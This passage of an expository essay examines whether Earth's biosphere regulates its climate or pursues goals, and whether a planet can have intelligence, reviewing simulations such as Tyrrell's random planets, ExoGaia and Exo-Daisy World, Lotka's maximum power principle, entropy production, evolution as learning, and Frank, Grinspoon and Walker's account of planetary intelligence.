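T is the planet's temperature, t is the time since life began, and φ sets a slow trend such as the brightening of a star. The function f(T) gives the rate at which all the planet's feedbacks together warm or cool it at each temperature. Tyrrell chose these rates at random, with no bias towards stability. He also gave each planet random temperature shocks to represent events such as asteroid impacts and huge volcanic eruptions. For an average planet, the expected numbers were about 12,000 shocks of around 2 degrees, 220 of around 8 degrees, and two or three of around 32 degrees.

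Tyrrell ran each planet 100 times, with different shocks and a different starting temperature each time. A run succeeded if the temperature stayed between −10 and 60 degrees for 3 billion years. About 1.45 per cent of the 10 million runs succeeded. Of the 100,000 planets, 8,710 succeeded at least once, but only one succeeded all 100 times. According to the University of Southampton (2020), where Tyrrell works, about 8,000 of the 8,710 succeeded fewer than 50 times, and about 4,500 succeeded fewer than 10 times.

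A planet with no feedbacks, which had only luck to rely on, failed all 1,000 times, while one with ideal feedbacks never failed. Most survivors were in between, with feedbacks that gave them a chance and shocks that happened not to be fatal.

The result most relevant to the Earth is that planets that survived one run had, on average, a 39 per cent chance of surviving another. That is about 27 times the rate for all planets, so surviving once is good evidence that a planet has helpful feedbacks. But a typical survivor would still probably fail a second run.

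The 39 per cent figure depends on how Tyrrell generated the planets, so we shouldn't apply it directly to the Earth. Real planets may tend towards stability, since any planet radiates more heat as it warms. Tyrrell tried 37 variations on the assumptions, and success rates differed greatly between them, but survival depended on both luck and feedback in every one. The simulation doesn't distinguish biological feedbacks from geological ones, so it can't show whether strong Gaia is true.

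*Gaian bottlenecks and planetary habitability maintained by evolving model biospheres* (Nicholson, Wilkinson and colleagues, 2018) addresses that question with ExoGaia, a model in which no geological process regulates temperature. Its planets have up to eight gases in the air, some that trap heat and some that reflect sunlight. Fixed geological reactions turn some gases into others, and microbes evolve to eat one gas and release another. Most of the planets would become far too hot without life. The team generated 100 planets at each of nine levels of geological connection, with more gases able to turn into one another at higher levels. They simulated each planet 100 times, usually introducing the microbes when the planet had warmed to their preferred temperature.

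On many of these planets, microbes regulated the temperature by eating gases that, on average, trapped heat. When the planet warmed towards their preferred temperature, they multiplied and ate more of the gases, so the planet cooled. The cold then reduced their numbers, the gases built up and the planet warmed again. This worked only when the planet was cooler than they preferred. When it was hotter, further warming killed microbes, which let the gases build up and warm the planet even more, and the microbes usually died out.

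Whether life survived depended largely on a planet's geology. Life lasted through all 100 runs on 1 planet in 100 at the lowest level of connection, but on 77 at the highest, because geological reactions there turned the microbes' waste back into food. On some planets in between, life died out early in some runs and lasted to the end in others. Nicholson and colleagues link this pattern to the idea of a "Gaian bottleneck", in which young life must quickly start regulating its planet's environment or go extinct.

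Across all nine levels, 44 planets would have had a comfortable temperature without life, but surprisingly, life lasted through every run on only one of them. The microbes had to eat, and eating cooled the air, which saved hot planets but made these mild ones too cold.

The ExoGaia model shows that simple organisms can keep a planet habitable without foresight, even if the individuals that contribute most don't benefit. But the team chose gases that mostly trap heat, gave every microbe the same fixed temperature preference and kept the star's brightness constant. They describe it as a thought experiment and warn against applying its numbers to real planets.

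We can't infer from the Earth's long habitability how often planets like it stay habitable, because of an observer selection effect. Intelligent observers took 3 or 4 billion years to evolve here, so we could only have found ourselves on a planet that had stayed habitable for about that long. Even if only one planet in a billion stayed habitable, any observers who evolved would look back on an unbroken history of life.

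The observer effect applies to regulation as well as luck. *Selection Principles for Gaia* (2019) points out that observers are likely to evolve on planets whose feedbacks help them persist, so on this view Gaia is partly an observer effect. Lenton and colleagues add that the rise of oxygen may look like progress only because brains like ours need so much of it, and planets where oxygen never rose would have no observers.

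Arthur rejects luck as an explanation of Gaia, however many planets there are. A trillion random guesses, one per planet, could be expected to find only about eight letters of the 23-letter phrase, and Arthur thinks that a system of linked planetary cycles must be at least as hard to find by chance. The strength of this argument depends on how complicated the Earth's regulation is. Luck is an implausible explanation if staying habitable requires dozens of parts to fit together, but much less luck is needed if a few rough feedbacks are enough, as on Tyrrell's planets. The carbonate-silicate cycle suggests that at least one useful feedback arises fairly easily on a planet with rain, volcanoes and moving plates.

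### The Earth's record

Rocks and fossils give some support to the idea that life regulates its environment. The clearest case is the supply of usable nitrogen in the sea. Most organisms can't use nitrogen gas, but certain microbes convert it into a form that others can use. The conversion takes a lot of energy, so these microbes do well when usable nitrogen is scarce and lose out to their competitors when it is plentiful. The resulting changes in their numbers steady the supply. As on Daisyworld, the microbes benefit from what they do, so organisms that benefit without contributing are less of a problem. But this doesn't show that life keeps the temperature habitable.

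Life may also have helped to steady the climate at times. About 56 million years ago, the Earth warmed sharply and then recovered. Tyrrell cites work that attributes the recovery to the burial of organic carbon, which comes from living things, rather than to rock weathering. Boyle and colleagues mention statistical studies in which past climate resembles the output of a sophisticated control system that responds to how long an error has lasted and how fast it is changing. This resemblance doesn't show what produces the control, and much of it could come from non-living processes such as rock weathering.

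In other episodes, life seems to have disrupted the climate rather than regulated it. In the Great Oxidation Event, between about 2.45 and 2.3 billion years ago, oxygen from photosynthesis began to build up in the air. Methane had probably been helping keep the planet warm, and the oxygen destroyed much of it. Nicholson and colleagues think this probably triggered an ice age. Much later, land plants sped up the weathering of rock, which removed carbon dioxide from the air and probably brought on another ice age.

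Ice may have covered almost the whole planet during the most extreme glaciations. Tyrrell treats these snowball glaciations as near misses, which support the view that chance played a part in keeping Earth habitable. Fossils suggest that algae survived the later ones, so some places at the surface must have stayed habitable. If carbon dioxide from volcanoes ended the freezes, as in most accounts, then a geological process ended a danger that life had helped to cause.

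The palaeontologist Peter Ward used such episodes to argue against Gaia. The Earth scientist James Kirchner argued that Gaia is only a metaphor, not a scientific theory. Arthur and Nicholson (2023), in *A Gaian Habitable Zone*, think selection by persistence answers both objections, because it gives the metaphor a mechanism and leads us to expect catastrophes as the planet passes through a series of stable periods that end in collapse. Lenton and colleagues similarly suggest that a snowball could act as a reset, after which the survivors form a new arrangement.

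This reply could make Gaia impossible to refute, since a stable climate and a frozen planet would both count in its favour. But Arthur and Nicholson also predict that the stable periods should get longer over time, which we can check. The first group of snowball glaciations ended more than 2 billion years ago and the next began about 720 million years ago, so the gap between them was well over a billion years. The last snowball ended about 635 million years ago, so the present period without one would have to continue for several hundred million more years to equal that gap. The record so far doesn't show the predicted trend, but two groups of events are too few to establish a trend either way.

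Kirchner's criticism is fair if "Gaia" means everything from nutrient cycles to a living planet. It is less fair to the narrower claims, which we can test one at a time. The evidence that life regulates some nutrients is fairly good. The evidence that it regulates temperature is much weaker, because life has cooled the planet dangerously as well as perhaps helping it recover, and a mechanism that doesn't need life can provide much of the same regulation.

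More evidence may have to come from other planets. Lenton and colleagues expect inhabited planets to be older on average if life tends to stabilise its surroundings than if it has no effect or destabilises them. To test this, astronomers would need to find many inhabited planets and know how long similar planets stay habitable without life.

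## What the biosphere could be said to pursue

Writers have suggested at least five outcomes the biosphere might be pursuing: a habitable planet, as much life as possible, the greatest flow of energy, the greatest production of entropy, and its own persistence. We can measure each at least roughly, so we can apply the four tests for a goal to each.

### Habitability

The Earth has a good record of recovery. According to *The coupling of Phanerozoic continental weathering and marine phosphorus cycle*, it has stayed habitable for animals for the past 540 million years, with no global glaciation and always enough oxygen for them. Thimsen (2024), in *Planetary Energy Flow and Entropy Production Rate by Earth*, cites average temperatures ranging from 10 to 40 degrees in that time, with repeated returns to about 20 degrees, sometimes after 10 million years or more. Rock weathering and the burial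 of organic carbon both remove carbon dioxide from the air, so the Earth can recover in more than one way.

It is uncertain how much life contributed to this. A goal of habitability also has to specify which organisms the planet should suit. *An early origin of oxygenic photosynthesis delays the Great Oxidation* describes oxygen as a waste product, which microbes were releasing by at least 2.5 billion years ago. Life had managed without it until then, and it was poisonous to many of the microbes then alive. The biosphere failed badly if its goal was a planet that suited its existing inhabitants, but succeeded after about 3 billion years if the goal was a planet fit for animals. We can choose the goal that fits only because we know what happened. We could also predict the release of oxygen from the chemistry of photosynthesis, but not from the goal of habitability.

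### Living mass and productivity

*The Woody Planet* puts the total mass of living things at about 550 billion tonnes of carbon. Plants account for 450 billion tonnes, and all animals, including people, for only 2 billion. But *Estimates for the Prebiotic Reaction Volume Necessary for the Origin of Life* treats 90 per cent of plant carbon as non-living wood, and leaving that out would cut the total to about 145 billion tonnes. We would have to decide whether to count this wood before asking whether the biosphere maximises living mass.

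Productivity, the rate at which photosynthesis produces organic matter, avoids this problem. Kleidon (2022), in *How to sustain the terrestrial biosphere in the Anthropocene?*, argues that life pushes against the physical limits on its productivity and raises them. Land plants turn only about 0.6 per cent of the sunlight absorbed at the surface into chemical energy, although the first step of photosynthesis is at least 76 per cent efficient. The main limit is the exchange of gases with the air. A plant loses about a kilogram of water for every 2 grams of carbon it takes in, so its growth depends on its water supply and on how fast the air above it mixes. Deep roots reach water left in the soil from the wet season, and Kleidon estimates that they raise land productivity by about 12 per cent.

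This is good evidence that plants can raise the limits. But a tree with deep roots gets the extra water itself, so competition among trees explains the roots without a planetary goal. Productivity is also well below what it could be. Kleidon calculates that irrigating dry places with water that now runs off the land could raise the land's production of biomass by about 32 per cent. The oceans have also had long periods of scarcity. *Exploring productivity hotspots in the Precambrian biosphere* (Stüeken, 2025) describes a deep ocean short of nutrients in the Proterozoic, an eon that lasted nearly 2 billion years. A supporter could reply that life was as productive as the available nutrients allowed, but then we need to know which limits to take as given.

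### Maximum power

The same difficulty affects a more general idea from the American biophysicist Alfred Lotka, who proposed in *Contribution to the Energetics of Evolution* (1922) that evolution maximises the flow of energy through living things.

Lotka reasoned that organisms that are better at capturing usable energy and directing it towards survival will outbreed their rivals. At first this may only divert energy from one species to another. But if some energy is going unused, selection will favour any organism that can capture it, and the total flow will rise. This can happen without any increase in living mass. Lotka imagined farmers who doubled the growth rate of their crops and harvested twice a year, which would feed twice as many people with no more crops standing in the fields at any time. He concluded that natural selection tends to maximise the flow of energy "so far as compatible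 with the constraints".

Lotka noted that selection can act only on organisms that arise, so evolution will follow the principle only if suitable organisms keep appearing, which he thought probable. He also admitted that he had not yet established what "compatible with the constraints" meant. *What did Lotka really say?* adds that Lotka was writing about available energy, the part that can do work, not energy in general.

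In 1955 the ecologist Howard Odum and the physicist Richard Pinkerton developed the idea into what became the maximum power principle. Hall and McWhirter (2023), in *Maximum power in evolution, ecology and economics*, explain it with a rope and pulley that use a basket of falling rocks to lift coal out of a mine. A light load of coal shoots to the top, but there isn't much of it. A load almost as heavy as the rocks delivers plenty of coal very slowly. Useful power is greatest somewhere in between. In the simplest mathematical case, it follows this rule:

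useful power ∝ e × (1 − e)

Here e is efficiency, the share of the energy supplied that does useful work. The product e(1 − e) is 0.25 when efficiency is 50 per cent, but only 0.09 when it is 10 or 90 per cent. Odum and Pinkerton therefore expected successful systems to waste about half their energy for the sake of speed.

Odum said the principle was extremely difficult, if not impossible, to test directly. Hall and two colleagues tried in a Puerto Rican forest. They predicted that net photosynthesis, what remains after the plants' own respiration, would peak partway up the mountains, because heat near sea level speeds up respiration and cloud higher up blocks the light. They found this peak, but heat and cloud would produce it whether or not forests evolve towards maximum power, so the result is weak evidence for the principle.

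*Photosynthetic exergy I. Thermodynamic limits for habitable-zone planets* (2026) calculates that the Earth produces oxygen at about a thousandth of the rate that the energy in sunlight would allow. The calculation is deliberately generous, and shortages of water and nutrients could account for much of the gap. But unless someone lists the constraints in advance, any flow of energy can count as the maximum those constraints allow. Bettencourt, in *Maximum Power as a Physical Principle of Evolution*, writes that Lotka's maximum power principle "must be true because it follows from the laws of physics". If so, the principle cannot help us tell a biosphere with a goal from one without. Supporters also apply it to streams, hurricanes and stars, none of which seems to have goals.

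In *Energy and Evolution*, Van Valen proposed instead that selection maximises only the energy used for growth and reproduction. A shrew that burns most of its food to keep warm scores high on Lotka's measure but much lower on Van Valen's.

### Entropy production

All this use of energy ends in waste heat, which has led some scientists to suggest that the biosphere maximises the production of entropy. *Revisiting the Gaia Hypothesis* (2011) describes Kleidon's version of Gaia, in which life has driven the Earth further and further from thermodynamic equilibrium, following a principle of maximum entropy production. Moroz and Chong (2026), in *Acceleration of energy dissipation by biological systems*, go further and argue that the laws of physics make it necessary for life to emerge. In their view, cells, bodies and societies each began using sources of energy that earlier processes could not.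 Irwin (2026), in *The Energy Dissipation Model of the Evolutionary Imperative*, applies a similar idea to everything that changes, including rolling boulders and cooling soup.

We can estimate the Earth's entropy production from the sunlight it absorbs, leaving out a correction for the pressure of light:

entropy production ≈ Q × (1/T_out − 1/T_in)

Q is the absorbed sunlight, which *An Information-Thermodynamic Accounting Framework for Planetary Biosphere Productivity* (2025) puts at about 1.2 × 10¹⁷ watts. T_in is the temperature of the Sun's surface, about 5,770 kelvin, and T_out is the temperature at which the Earth radiates heat to space, about 255 kelvin. The result is about 450 terawatts per kelvin.

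As *Multiverse Predictions for Habitability* (2019) points out, most of this entropy production comes from turning sunlight into radiation of lower frequency, which bare rock does too. The Earth reflects about 30 per cent of the sunlight that reaches it. A lifeless Earth as dark as the Moon would reflect only about 10 per cent and radiate at about 272 kelvin. The formula gives about 540 terawatts per kelvin for such a planet, a fifth more than the living Earth produces. Kleidon would not count this against life, because light that the ground absorbs and re-emits does no work. But if we count only energy that does work, the proposed goal is again to maximise power.

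Meysman and Bruers (2010), in *Ecosystem functioning and maximum entropy production*, tested the idea with models of deep-sea mud, where organisms live on dead matter sinking from above. When the only organisms were bacteria, the mud settled into whichever possible state produced the most entropy. When they added a predator that ate the bacteria, the mud settled into a state that included the predator, although it would have produced more entropy without the predator. When the predator could eat the dead matter as well, more food led to less entropy production over part of the range. Living mud always produced more entropy than sterile mud. The models therefore support the claim that life increases entropy production, but not that it maximises it.

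Satellite data have not settled whether the Earth maximises power or entropy production. Thimsen found that between 2002 and 2023 the Earth's absorption of sunlight rose by about 1,000 terawatts and its entropy production by 1 to 2 terawatts per kelvin. Both results fit the two hypotheses equally well, but they support each only weakly, because a steady value would also have fitted, as a sign that the Earth was already at its maximum. Thimsen considers it a mistake to call either outcome a goal. A hot drink cools to room temperature because of a natural law, not by choice, and Thimsen thinks the Earth is following a law in the same way.

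### Persistence

Life has lasted for at least 3.5 billion years and has recovered from every disaster so far, in a great variety of ways. But things can last without trying to. Arthur discusses Van Valen's example of weathering granite, whose feldspar and mica dissolve while its quartz survives as beach sand. Arthur classes this as a sieve rather than cumulative selection, but accepts that even cumulative selection may describe too many processes.

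Persistence also fits too many outcomes. A planet covered in rainforest and one with a few bacteria deep in its rocks would both count as successes, so assuming that the biosphere aims to persist hardly helps us predict what it will do next.

The table gives a rough verdict on each candidate.

| Candidate | Recovery after disturbance | Varied routes | Better prediction than mechanism alone | Evidence against rival goals |
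|---|---|---|---|---|
| Habitability | Good, partly thanks to rock | Yes | No | Weak: depends on which organisms we have in mind |
| Living mass or productivity | Good: forests and plankton grow back | Yes | No: competition among organisms explains it | Weak: mass and productivity can diverge |
| Energy flow | Fair: life spreads back to unused energy | Yes | Slight, unless "constraints" can excuse anything | Weak: Van Valen's measure fits much of the same evidence |
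| Entropy production | Fair, for the same reason | Yes | No: it fails in models with predators | Weak: satellite data also fit maximum power |
| Persistence | Perfect so far | Yes | No | None: every surviving biosphere fits |

### Natural selection as a search

Perhaps we should look for intelligence in natural selection, the process that designed the organisms. It has solved very hard problems, including flight and vision, and several researchers argue that it does so by learning.

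In *How Can Evolution Learn?* (2016), Richard Watson and Eörs Szathmáry argue that evolution and learning share formal principles. Selection acts on the links between genes as well as on individual traits. If two traits have often been useful together, selection can strengthen the links that make them develop together, much as a neural network strengthens the connections between units that are active at the same time. A single mutation may later change both traits in a useful combination. This could help a species cope with new conditions that have something in common with past ones.

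Watson and Szathmáry extend the argument to ecosystems. As species adapt to one another, a community can store a kind of memory of which species used to flourish together. This extension is the part of the argument most relevant to the biosphere, but also the weakest evidence of a goal, because nothing rewards the community for storing combinations that are good for it.

In *Evolvability* (2009), the computer scientist Leslie Valiant asks what evolution can learn in a reasonable time. He treats an organism as a rule for responding to its surroundings, and evolution as a search that makes slight changes to the rule and selects among them only by overall performance. A rule such as "respond if any of these signals is present" can evolve efficiently under suitable conditions, but one such as "respond if an odd number of these signals is present" can't. With the second rule, an organism that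 counts almost the right set of signals does no better than one that guesses, so selection can't favour partial progress towards the rule.

*Algorithms, games, and evolution*, by Erick Chastain, Adi Livnat and colleagues (2014), identifies a particular learning algorithm in sexual populations under weak selection. It concerns alleles, the alternative versions of a gene:

new share = old share × allele's average fitness ÷ population's average fitness

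If two alleles are equally common and one gives its carriers 2 per cent more offspring, that allele's share rises from 50 to about 50.5 per cent in a generation. Computer scientists use almost the same rule to combine advice from several experts, giving more weight to those who have done well. The paper shows that selection on each gene in effect balances past success against keeping a variety of alleles. So a population can run a good learning algorithm even though nothing in it is trying to learn.

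Yudkowsky emphasises how badly evolution compares with a human designer. *Evolutions Are Stupid (But Work Anyway)* (2007) uses two standard approximations for a new mutation with a fitness advantage s in a population of N:

chance of spreading to the whole population ≈ 2s

average time to spread ≈ 2 ln(N)/s generations

A mutation that gives a 3 per cent reproductive advantage has only a 6 per cent chance of spreading through a population of 100,000. If it does spread, it takes about 770 generations, or roughly 19,000 years in a species with 25-year generations, whereas an engineer could put a 3 per cent improvement into next year's model.

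Evolution also lacks foresight, as Yudkowsky stresses in *An Alien God* (2007). It can't accept a loss now for a larger gain later. The Wolfram Institute's *Why Does Biological Evolution Work?* illustrates this with simple computer programs that grow patterns of coloured cells. The model makes random changes to a program's rule and rejects any that make the pattern die sooner or grow for ever. One search took 169 changes to reach a pattern that was only 9 changes away. In one family of rules, an exhaustive search found 77 patterns that eventually die out. Evolution from a blank start could reach 75 of them. Every path to the other two passed through a rule it would have rejected.

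Estimates of how much genetic information evolution adds in each generation vary widely. Robert Worden's *A Speed Limit for Evolution* (1995) concludes that the genetic information expressed in a species' bodies and behaviour typically grows by at most a few bits per generation, and that any one part, such as the brain, gains only a fraction of a bit. On this estimate, at most about 5 kilobytes of genetic design information separate the human brain from the chimpanzee's.

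The physicist David MacKay reached a much higher figure for sexual species in *Information Theory, Inference, and Learning Algorithms* (2003). In his model, each bit of the genome is either good or bad, fitness is the number of good bits, and the fitter half of the offspring survive. An asexual species then gains about 1 bit per generation, while a sexual species can gain up to roughly the square root of its genome size, or about 10,000 bits for a genome of 100 million bits. Sex reshuffles the genes, so some offspring get many more good bits than others, and selection can favour many good bits at once. The 10,000-bit figure is probably optimistic, because real genes often depend on one another in ways the model leaves out.

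There is fairly good evidence that evolution learns in a limited sense, even on the lower estimates. But each lineage learns to solve its own problems, and its solutions often create problems for other lineages.

### Whose goal would it be?

*An Alien God* notes that foxes seem well designed to catch rabbits, and rabbits to escape foxes. A single designer who wanted either outcome would not have designed both animals this way. Saying that evolution maximises fitness doesn't give the biosphere a single goal, because fitness measures how well one lineage does compared with others, and the biosphere as a whole has no competitors on Earth.

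In *Agents and Goals in Evolution* (2018), the philosopher Samir Okasha argues that we can treat an evolved thing as an agent only if its traits have a unity of purpose, meaning that they contribute to a single overall goal. A fox's ears, legs and teeth all help the fox to survive and breed. The unity isn't perfect, since some genes get into more than their fair share of sperm at the animal's expense, but it is good enough for us to say what the fox is pursuing. In the biosphere, by contrast, parts such as the fox's teeth and the rabbit's legs work against each other.

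Parts that work against each other can still serve the same whole, as the biceps and triceps do when one bends the arm and the other straightens it. The genes for both muscles usually succeed or fail together because they leave the body in the same sperm or eggs. Fox and rabbit genes have no such shared route to the next generation, so if foxes help the biosphere by stopping rabbits from eating all the grass, that is generally a side effect of eating rabbits.

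Okasha is also wary of treating natural selection as the agent, as people do when they talk about what Mother Nature wants. *Intelligence or Evolution?* distinguishes outcomes that someone was trying to produce from outcomes that selective forces favoured. Selection favoured a taste for sugar because sugar provided energy, but people who want something sweet may be just as happy with a sweetener that provides none. People also use contraception, although selection shaped their desires by favouring ancestors who had children. Similarly, a fox wants to catch the rabbit, not to spread its genes or increase the flow of energy through the biosphere.

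A modest version of Lotka's principle is the best supported of the five candidates. When usable energy and the materials of life are left unused, organisms tend eventually to evolve ways of using them, and the total flow of energy rises. Deep roots are a small example. Hall and McWhirter cite three much larger ones: the origin of photosynthesis, the later evolution of the kind that splits water and releases oxygen, and the spread of that kind to organisms with complex cells. This version gives some indication of what life is likely to do next, without requiring the flow to reach a maximum.

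It is still only a tendency. Competition among lineages explains the rise, and we know of nothing in the biosphere that adjusts to restore the total when it falls. In the model of deep-sea mud, a predator's arrival reduced the energy flowing through the system, and the predator stayed. Some ecologists call this kind of direction without a final goal an "orientor", the term used in *The Entropy of Entropy*.

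## Planetary intelligence as Frank, Grinspoon and Walker define it

Even if evolution learns, it doesn't give the biosphere a goal of its own. In 2022 the astrophysicist Adam Frank, the astrobiologist David Grinspoon and the physicist Sara Walker looked instead for intelligence in the feedback loops that connect life with air, water and rock. They suggest that a planet as a whole can have intelligence, not only the organisms living on it.

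Frank, Grinspoon and Walker define planetary intelligence as collective knowledge that a planet's inhabitants acquire and apply on a planetary scale, and that becomes part of how the planet's connected systems work. The worldwide effort to save the ozone layer comes close, but they call it only "nascent", because individuals and governments made the decisions. Full planetary intelligence would have to be more than the sum of such local activity.

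### Five properties and four stages

They propose five properties that a planet with this kind of intelligence should have.

| Property | What it means | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Emergence | The whole behaves in ways we can't predict from its parts, and then affects how the parts behave | A culture that shapes its members' decisions |
| Networks | Physical and chemical processes link living things with air, water and rock | Leaves releasing water vapour into the air |
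| Semantic information | Some of the information flowing through the networks matters to the system's survival | A bacterium detecting which way the sugar lies |
| Complex adaptive system | Partly independent agents create patterns that influence the agents in turn | A democracy |
| Autopoiesis | The system makes and maintains the things it depends on | A living cell |

Being a network is little evidence of intelligence, since the nuclear reactions inside a star also form one. Autopoiesis, or self-production, is a much stricter criterion. The biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela developed the idea to explain what makes something alive. A cell's chemistry builds the membrane that keeps its molecules from drifting apart. A car factory, by contrast, makes cars but relies on other people to make its machines. Margulis thought that Gaia, like a cell, was autopoietic.

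Frank, Grinspoon and Walker use these properties to describe four stages in a planet's history. In an immature biosphere, life exists but has little influence on the planet. The Earth was like this until roughly 2.5 billion years ago, when photosynthesis made oxygen abundant. In a mature biosphere, life strongly affects the air, sea and rock, and its feedbacks may help keep them stable. The Earth now has an immature technosphere, in which industry changes the planet without anyone steering the changes towards civilisation's long-term health. In a mature technosphere, people would deliberately adjust their activities to keep both civilisation and the biosphere going.

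A mature technosphere might repair its ozone layer within decades, deflect asteroids over thousands of years and, if that is possible, alter its star over millions. It wouldn't need a world government. Even a benevolent dictator who ran the planet well would not make the planet intelligent in Frank, Grinspoon and Walker's sense, because the control would be local. *Save 2050* (2026) proposes a way to build part of such a system. People and machines would together model the Earth and its societies, predict possible futures and use the predictions to guide collective action.

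To suggest how a planet without people could know anything, Frank, Grinspoon and Walker start with microbes, which can sense their surroundings, remember and communicate. *Myxococcus xanthus*, for example, hunts in packs. They conjecture that what microbes know might combine into something larger. A change in the oxygen level isn't a signal to anything on a lifeless planet, but they suggest that on a planet with life it can set off responses that affect whether life continues.

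### Why today's Earth ranks low

Frank, Grinspoon and Walker rank today's Earth below a mature biosphere. They accept that civilisation has most of the five properties, including networks that carry an enormous amount of meaningful information. But it falls short on autopoiesis because it damages the climate and ecosystems it depends on. Their chart comparing planets is schematic, and they did not measure any of the properties.

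For evidence that civilisation is unstable, they cite a model that Frank helped to build. Savitch, Frank and colleagues (2021), in *Triggering A Climate Change Dominated "Anthropocene"*, simulated planets whose inhabitants get all their energy by burning fuel. Burning more fuel raises the birth rate, but it also warms the planet, and the death rate rises with the square of the warming. The outcome depends mainly on one ratio:

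γ = time the population takes to grow ÷ time a full planet takes to overheat

The numerator of γ is the time the population would take to grow about 2.7-fold at its natural rate. The denominator is the time the largest population the planet could feed would take to warm it by as much as the civilisation can tolerate, which they set at 5 degrees for the Earth. If growth takes 200 years and overheating takes 100, γ is 2. The Earth's history since 1820 fits a value of 1.94.

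When γ is well above 1, the climate stops the population from growing long before it reaches the number the planet can feed. On one simulated planet, slightly further from its star than Earth is from the Sun, γ was 2.66. The planet could have fed 20 billion people, but the population peaked at 10.5 billion and then halved within about two centuries. On another planet, with a γ of 181, the population peaked at about a thousandth of the number the planet could feed. Savitch and colleagues tried a wide range of orbits and starting temperatures, and γ fell below 1 only in the outermost orbits.

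Frank, Grinspoon and Walker treat a γ below 1 as the mark of a stable, sustainable civilisation, but the model by Savitch and colleagues doesn't support this. Nothing in the model removes carbon dioxide from the air, so the planet keeps warming as long as its inhabitants burn fuel. A low γ therefore only postpones the decline. With a γ of 0.05, the population fills the planet and then declines over a period about 20 times as long as the growth time. Savitch and colleagues also warn that a population at the planet's limit faces dangers their model leaves out.

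The model also leaves out any response by the inhabitants, such as switching to solar power. It shows what might happen to a civilisation that ignores what it knows about the climate, but it can't show how much the outcome would change if the civilisation used that knowledge, as a planetary intelligence is supposed to.

### Information that matters

Saying that a planet knows something requires a definition of knowledge that doesn't assume a brain. Frank, Grinspoon and Walker look to the theory of semantic information for one. *Semantic information, autonomous agency, and nonequilibrium statistical physics* (Kolchinsky and Wolpert, 2018) defines semantic information as the information about its surroundings that a system has and needs in order to keep existing.

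They find it by imagining that someone scrambles what the system knows. Suppose a bird has hidden food around a forest and remembers where. If we move it to a random forest, its memories become useless and it is more likely to die within a year. But if we swap rocks between fields, they last just as long as before. A hurricane moved to another patch of warm ocean will also be much the same an hour later. The bird's information about its surroundings therefore has a high value, while the rock's and the hurricane's have very little:

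value of information = viability with the information intact − viability after scrambling it

Viability is how well the system keeps itself in existence. Kolchinsky and Wolpert measure it by low entropy, because few arrangements of atoms are alive. The value of information can also be negative. For example, a mutant bacterium that sensed food and swam away from it would be more likely to survive with its senses scrambled.

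A simple model shows that not all of a system's information matters to it. A creature stands in the middle of a row of five places, one of which contains food. It knows which one, and it can reach food in its own place or an adjacent one without moving. The food is equally likely to be in any of the five places, so the creature has log₂ 5, or about 2.32, bits of information about it.

Now suppose we scramble only its knowledge of which of the three middle places has the food. It still eats, because it can reach all three. If we also scramble the difference between the far left and the far right, it will sometimes walk the wrong way and starve. The creature therefore needs to know only whether the food is far left, near or far right, which have probabilities of 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2:

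semantic information = 0.2 × log₂(1/0.2) + 0.6 × log₂(1/0.6) + 0.2 × log₂(1/0.2) ≈ 1.37 bits

The other 0.95 bits are accurate but make no difference to its survival.

As with Legg and Hutter's measure, we have to choose a boundary and a standard of success before we can apply this to a planet. We also have to choose how long to wait before measuring viability, which matters a great deal for civilisation. Knowing where to find coal has helped people live longer and have more children, but the same knowledge could have negative value over several centuries if they burn too much of it.

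Kolchinsky and Wolpert suggest making such choices less arbitrary by searching for the boundaries and timescales that give the most semantic information. On this view, the more semantic information a system has, the more it counts as an agent. The search might show whether the biosphere is a better candidate for agency than a forest or a single fox, but they leave the details for future work.

### A planet of daisies again

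As with MEG, researchers need models to apply this to a planet. *Exo-Daisy World* (Sowinski, Ghoshal and Frank, 2024) adapts Daisyworld, the imaginary planet whose black and white daisies regulate its temperature. In this version, the star's brightness fluctuates by about 5 per cent, and the planet takes time to warm up or cool down.

They varied the star's average brightness from 0.3 to 2.4 times the level that would give a bare planet the daisies' ideal temperature. They also varied the range of temperatures the daisies could bear. This gave 51,200 combinations, and they ran each one 500 times. For comparison, they simulated lifeless planets at 400 brightness levels.

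The team defined viability as the share of habitable ground that daisies covered. They also calculated how much information different parts of the model gave about one another. They treated the two colours of daisy as the agent, and the planet's temperature and the star's brightness as its environment.

On a lifeless planet, we can infer a lot about the star's brightness from the temperature. Where daisies were thriving, they usually weakened this connection, while the areas of black and white daisies came to carry overlapping information about the environment. We should expect this from regulation. In a house with a good thermostat, we can infer little about the weather from the indoor temperature, but a lot from the boiler's fuel use.

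The team then compared viability with the amount of information the daisies and their environment shared. In most results, daisies were either plentiful and shared a lot of information with their environment, or scarce and shared little. Viability rose sharply at around 2.5 bits of shared information and again at around 3.5, out of a possible 4.64. Above about 3.5 bits, more information made no difference. Sowinski and colleagues suggest that daisies may need about 3.5 bits to establish themselves but only about 2.5 to survive afterwards. They add that the exact figures depend on how they grouped the data.

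They left out the scrambling because testing every possible way of doing it would have taken too much computing. They therefore don't claim to have found a strict threshold for semantic information. This is a serious gap because if all the daisies die, the area they cover is always zero, and a number that never changes can't carry information about anything. Failing planets would therefore show little shared information even if information did nothing to keep daisies alive.

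*The Physics of Life* (2025) includes Daisyworld among the models in which such thresholds have appeared. The evidence is better for another model, a simulated forager, because researchers added noise to what it sensed. A little noise did no harm, but beyond a certain level it reduced the forager's chances of survival. The paper also proposes experiments with flow reactors and synthetic cells. These could test the theory better than Daisyworld, though they would still be very different from a planet.

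### How much information flows

Other researchers have tried to estimate how much information moves around the planet, whether or not it is useful. Lingam, Frank and Balbi (2023), in *Planetary Scale Information Transmission in the Biosphere and Technosphere*, began with bacteria and similar single-celled organisms living in slimy films. They multiplied the number of cells by the number of neighbours each can signal to, the share signalling at any moment and the rate for each pair:

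7 × 10²⁹ × 6 × 0.004 × 0.0001 ≈ 1.7 × 10²⁴ bits per second

Lingam and colleagues estimated that human conversation carries only about 3 × 10¹¹ bits per second, assuming that 8 billion people each talk with about 10 others for a tenth of the time, at 39 bits per second. The internet carried about 3.8 × 10¹⁴ bits per second in 2017. Even after five more years of growth, the technosphere's flow was about a billion times smaller than the biosphere's. If internet traffic kept growing by 26 per cent a year, it would exceed the biosphere's flow in about 2113, but they warn that the growth may not last that long.

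The estimate for the biosphere is very rough, because they had little evidence about how often cells signal and based the rate for each pair largely on laboratory experiments with one species, *E. coli*. They also counted every bit equally, so a tsunami warning counts as much as a cat video of the same size. They suggest measuring semantic information in future.

We would learn little about planetary intelligence even from an accurate total. In this calculation, each cell signals only to its immediate neighbours, so the huge figure is a sum of tiny exchanges.

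### Does what organisms know add up?

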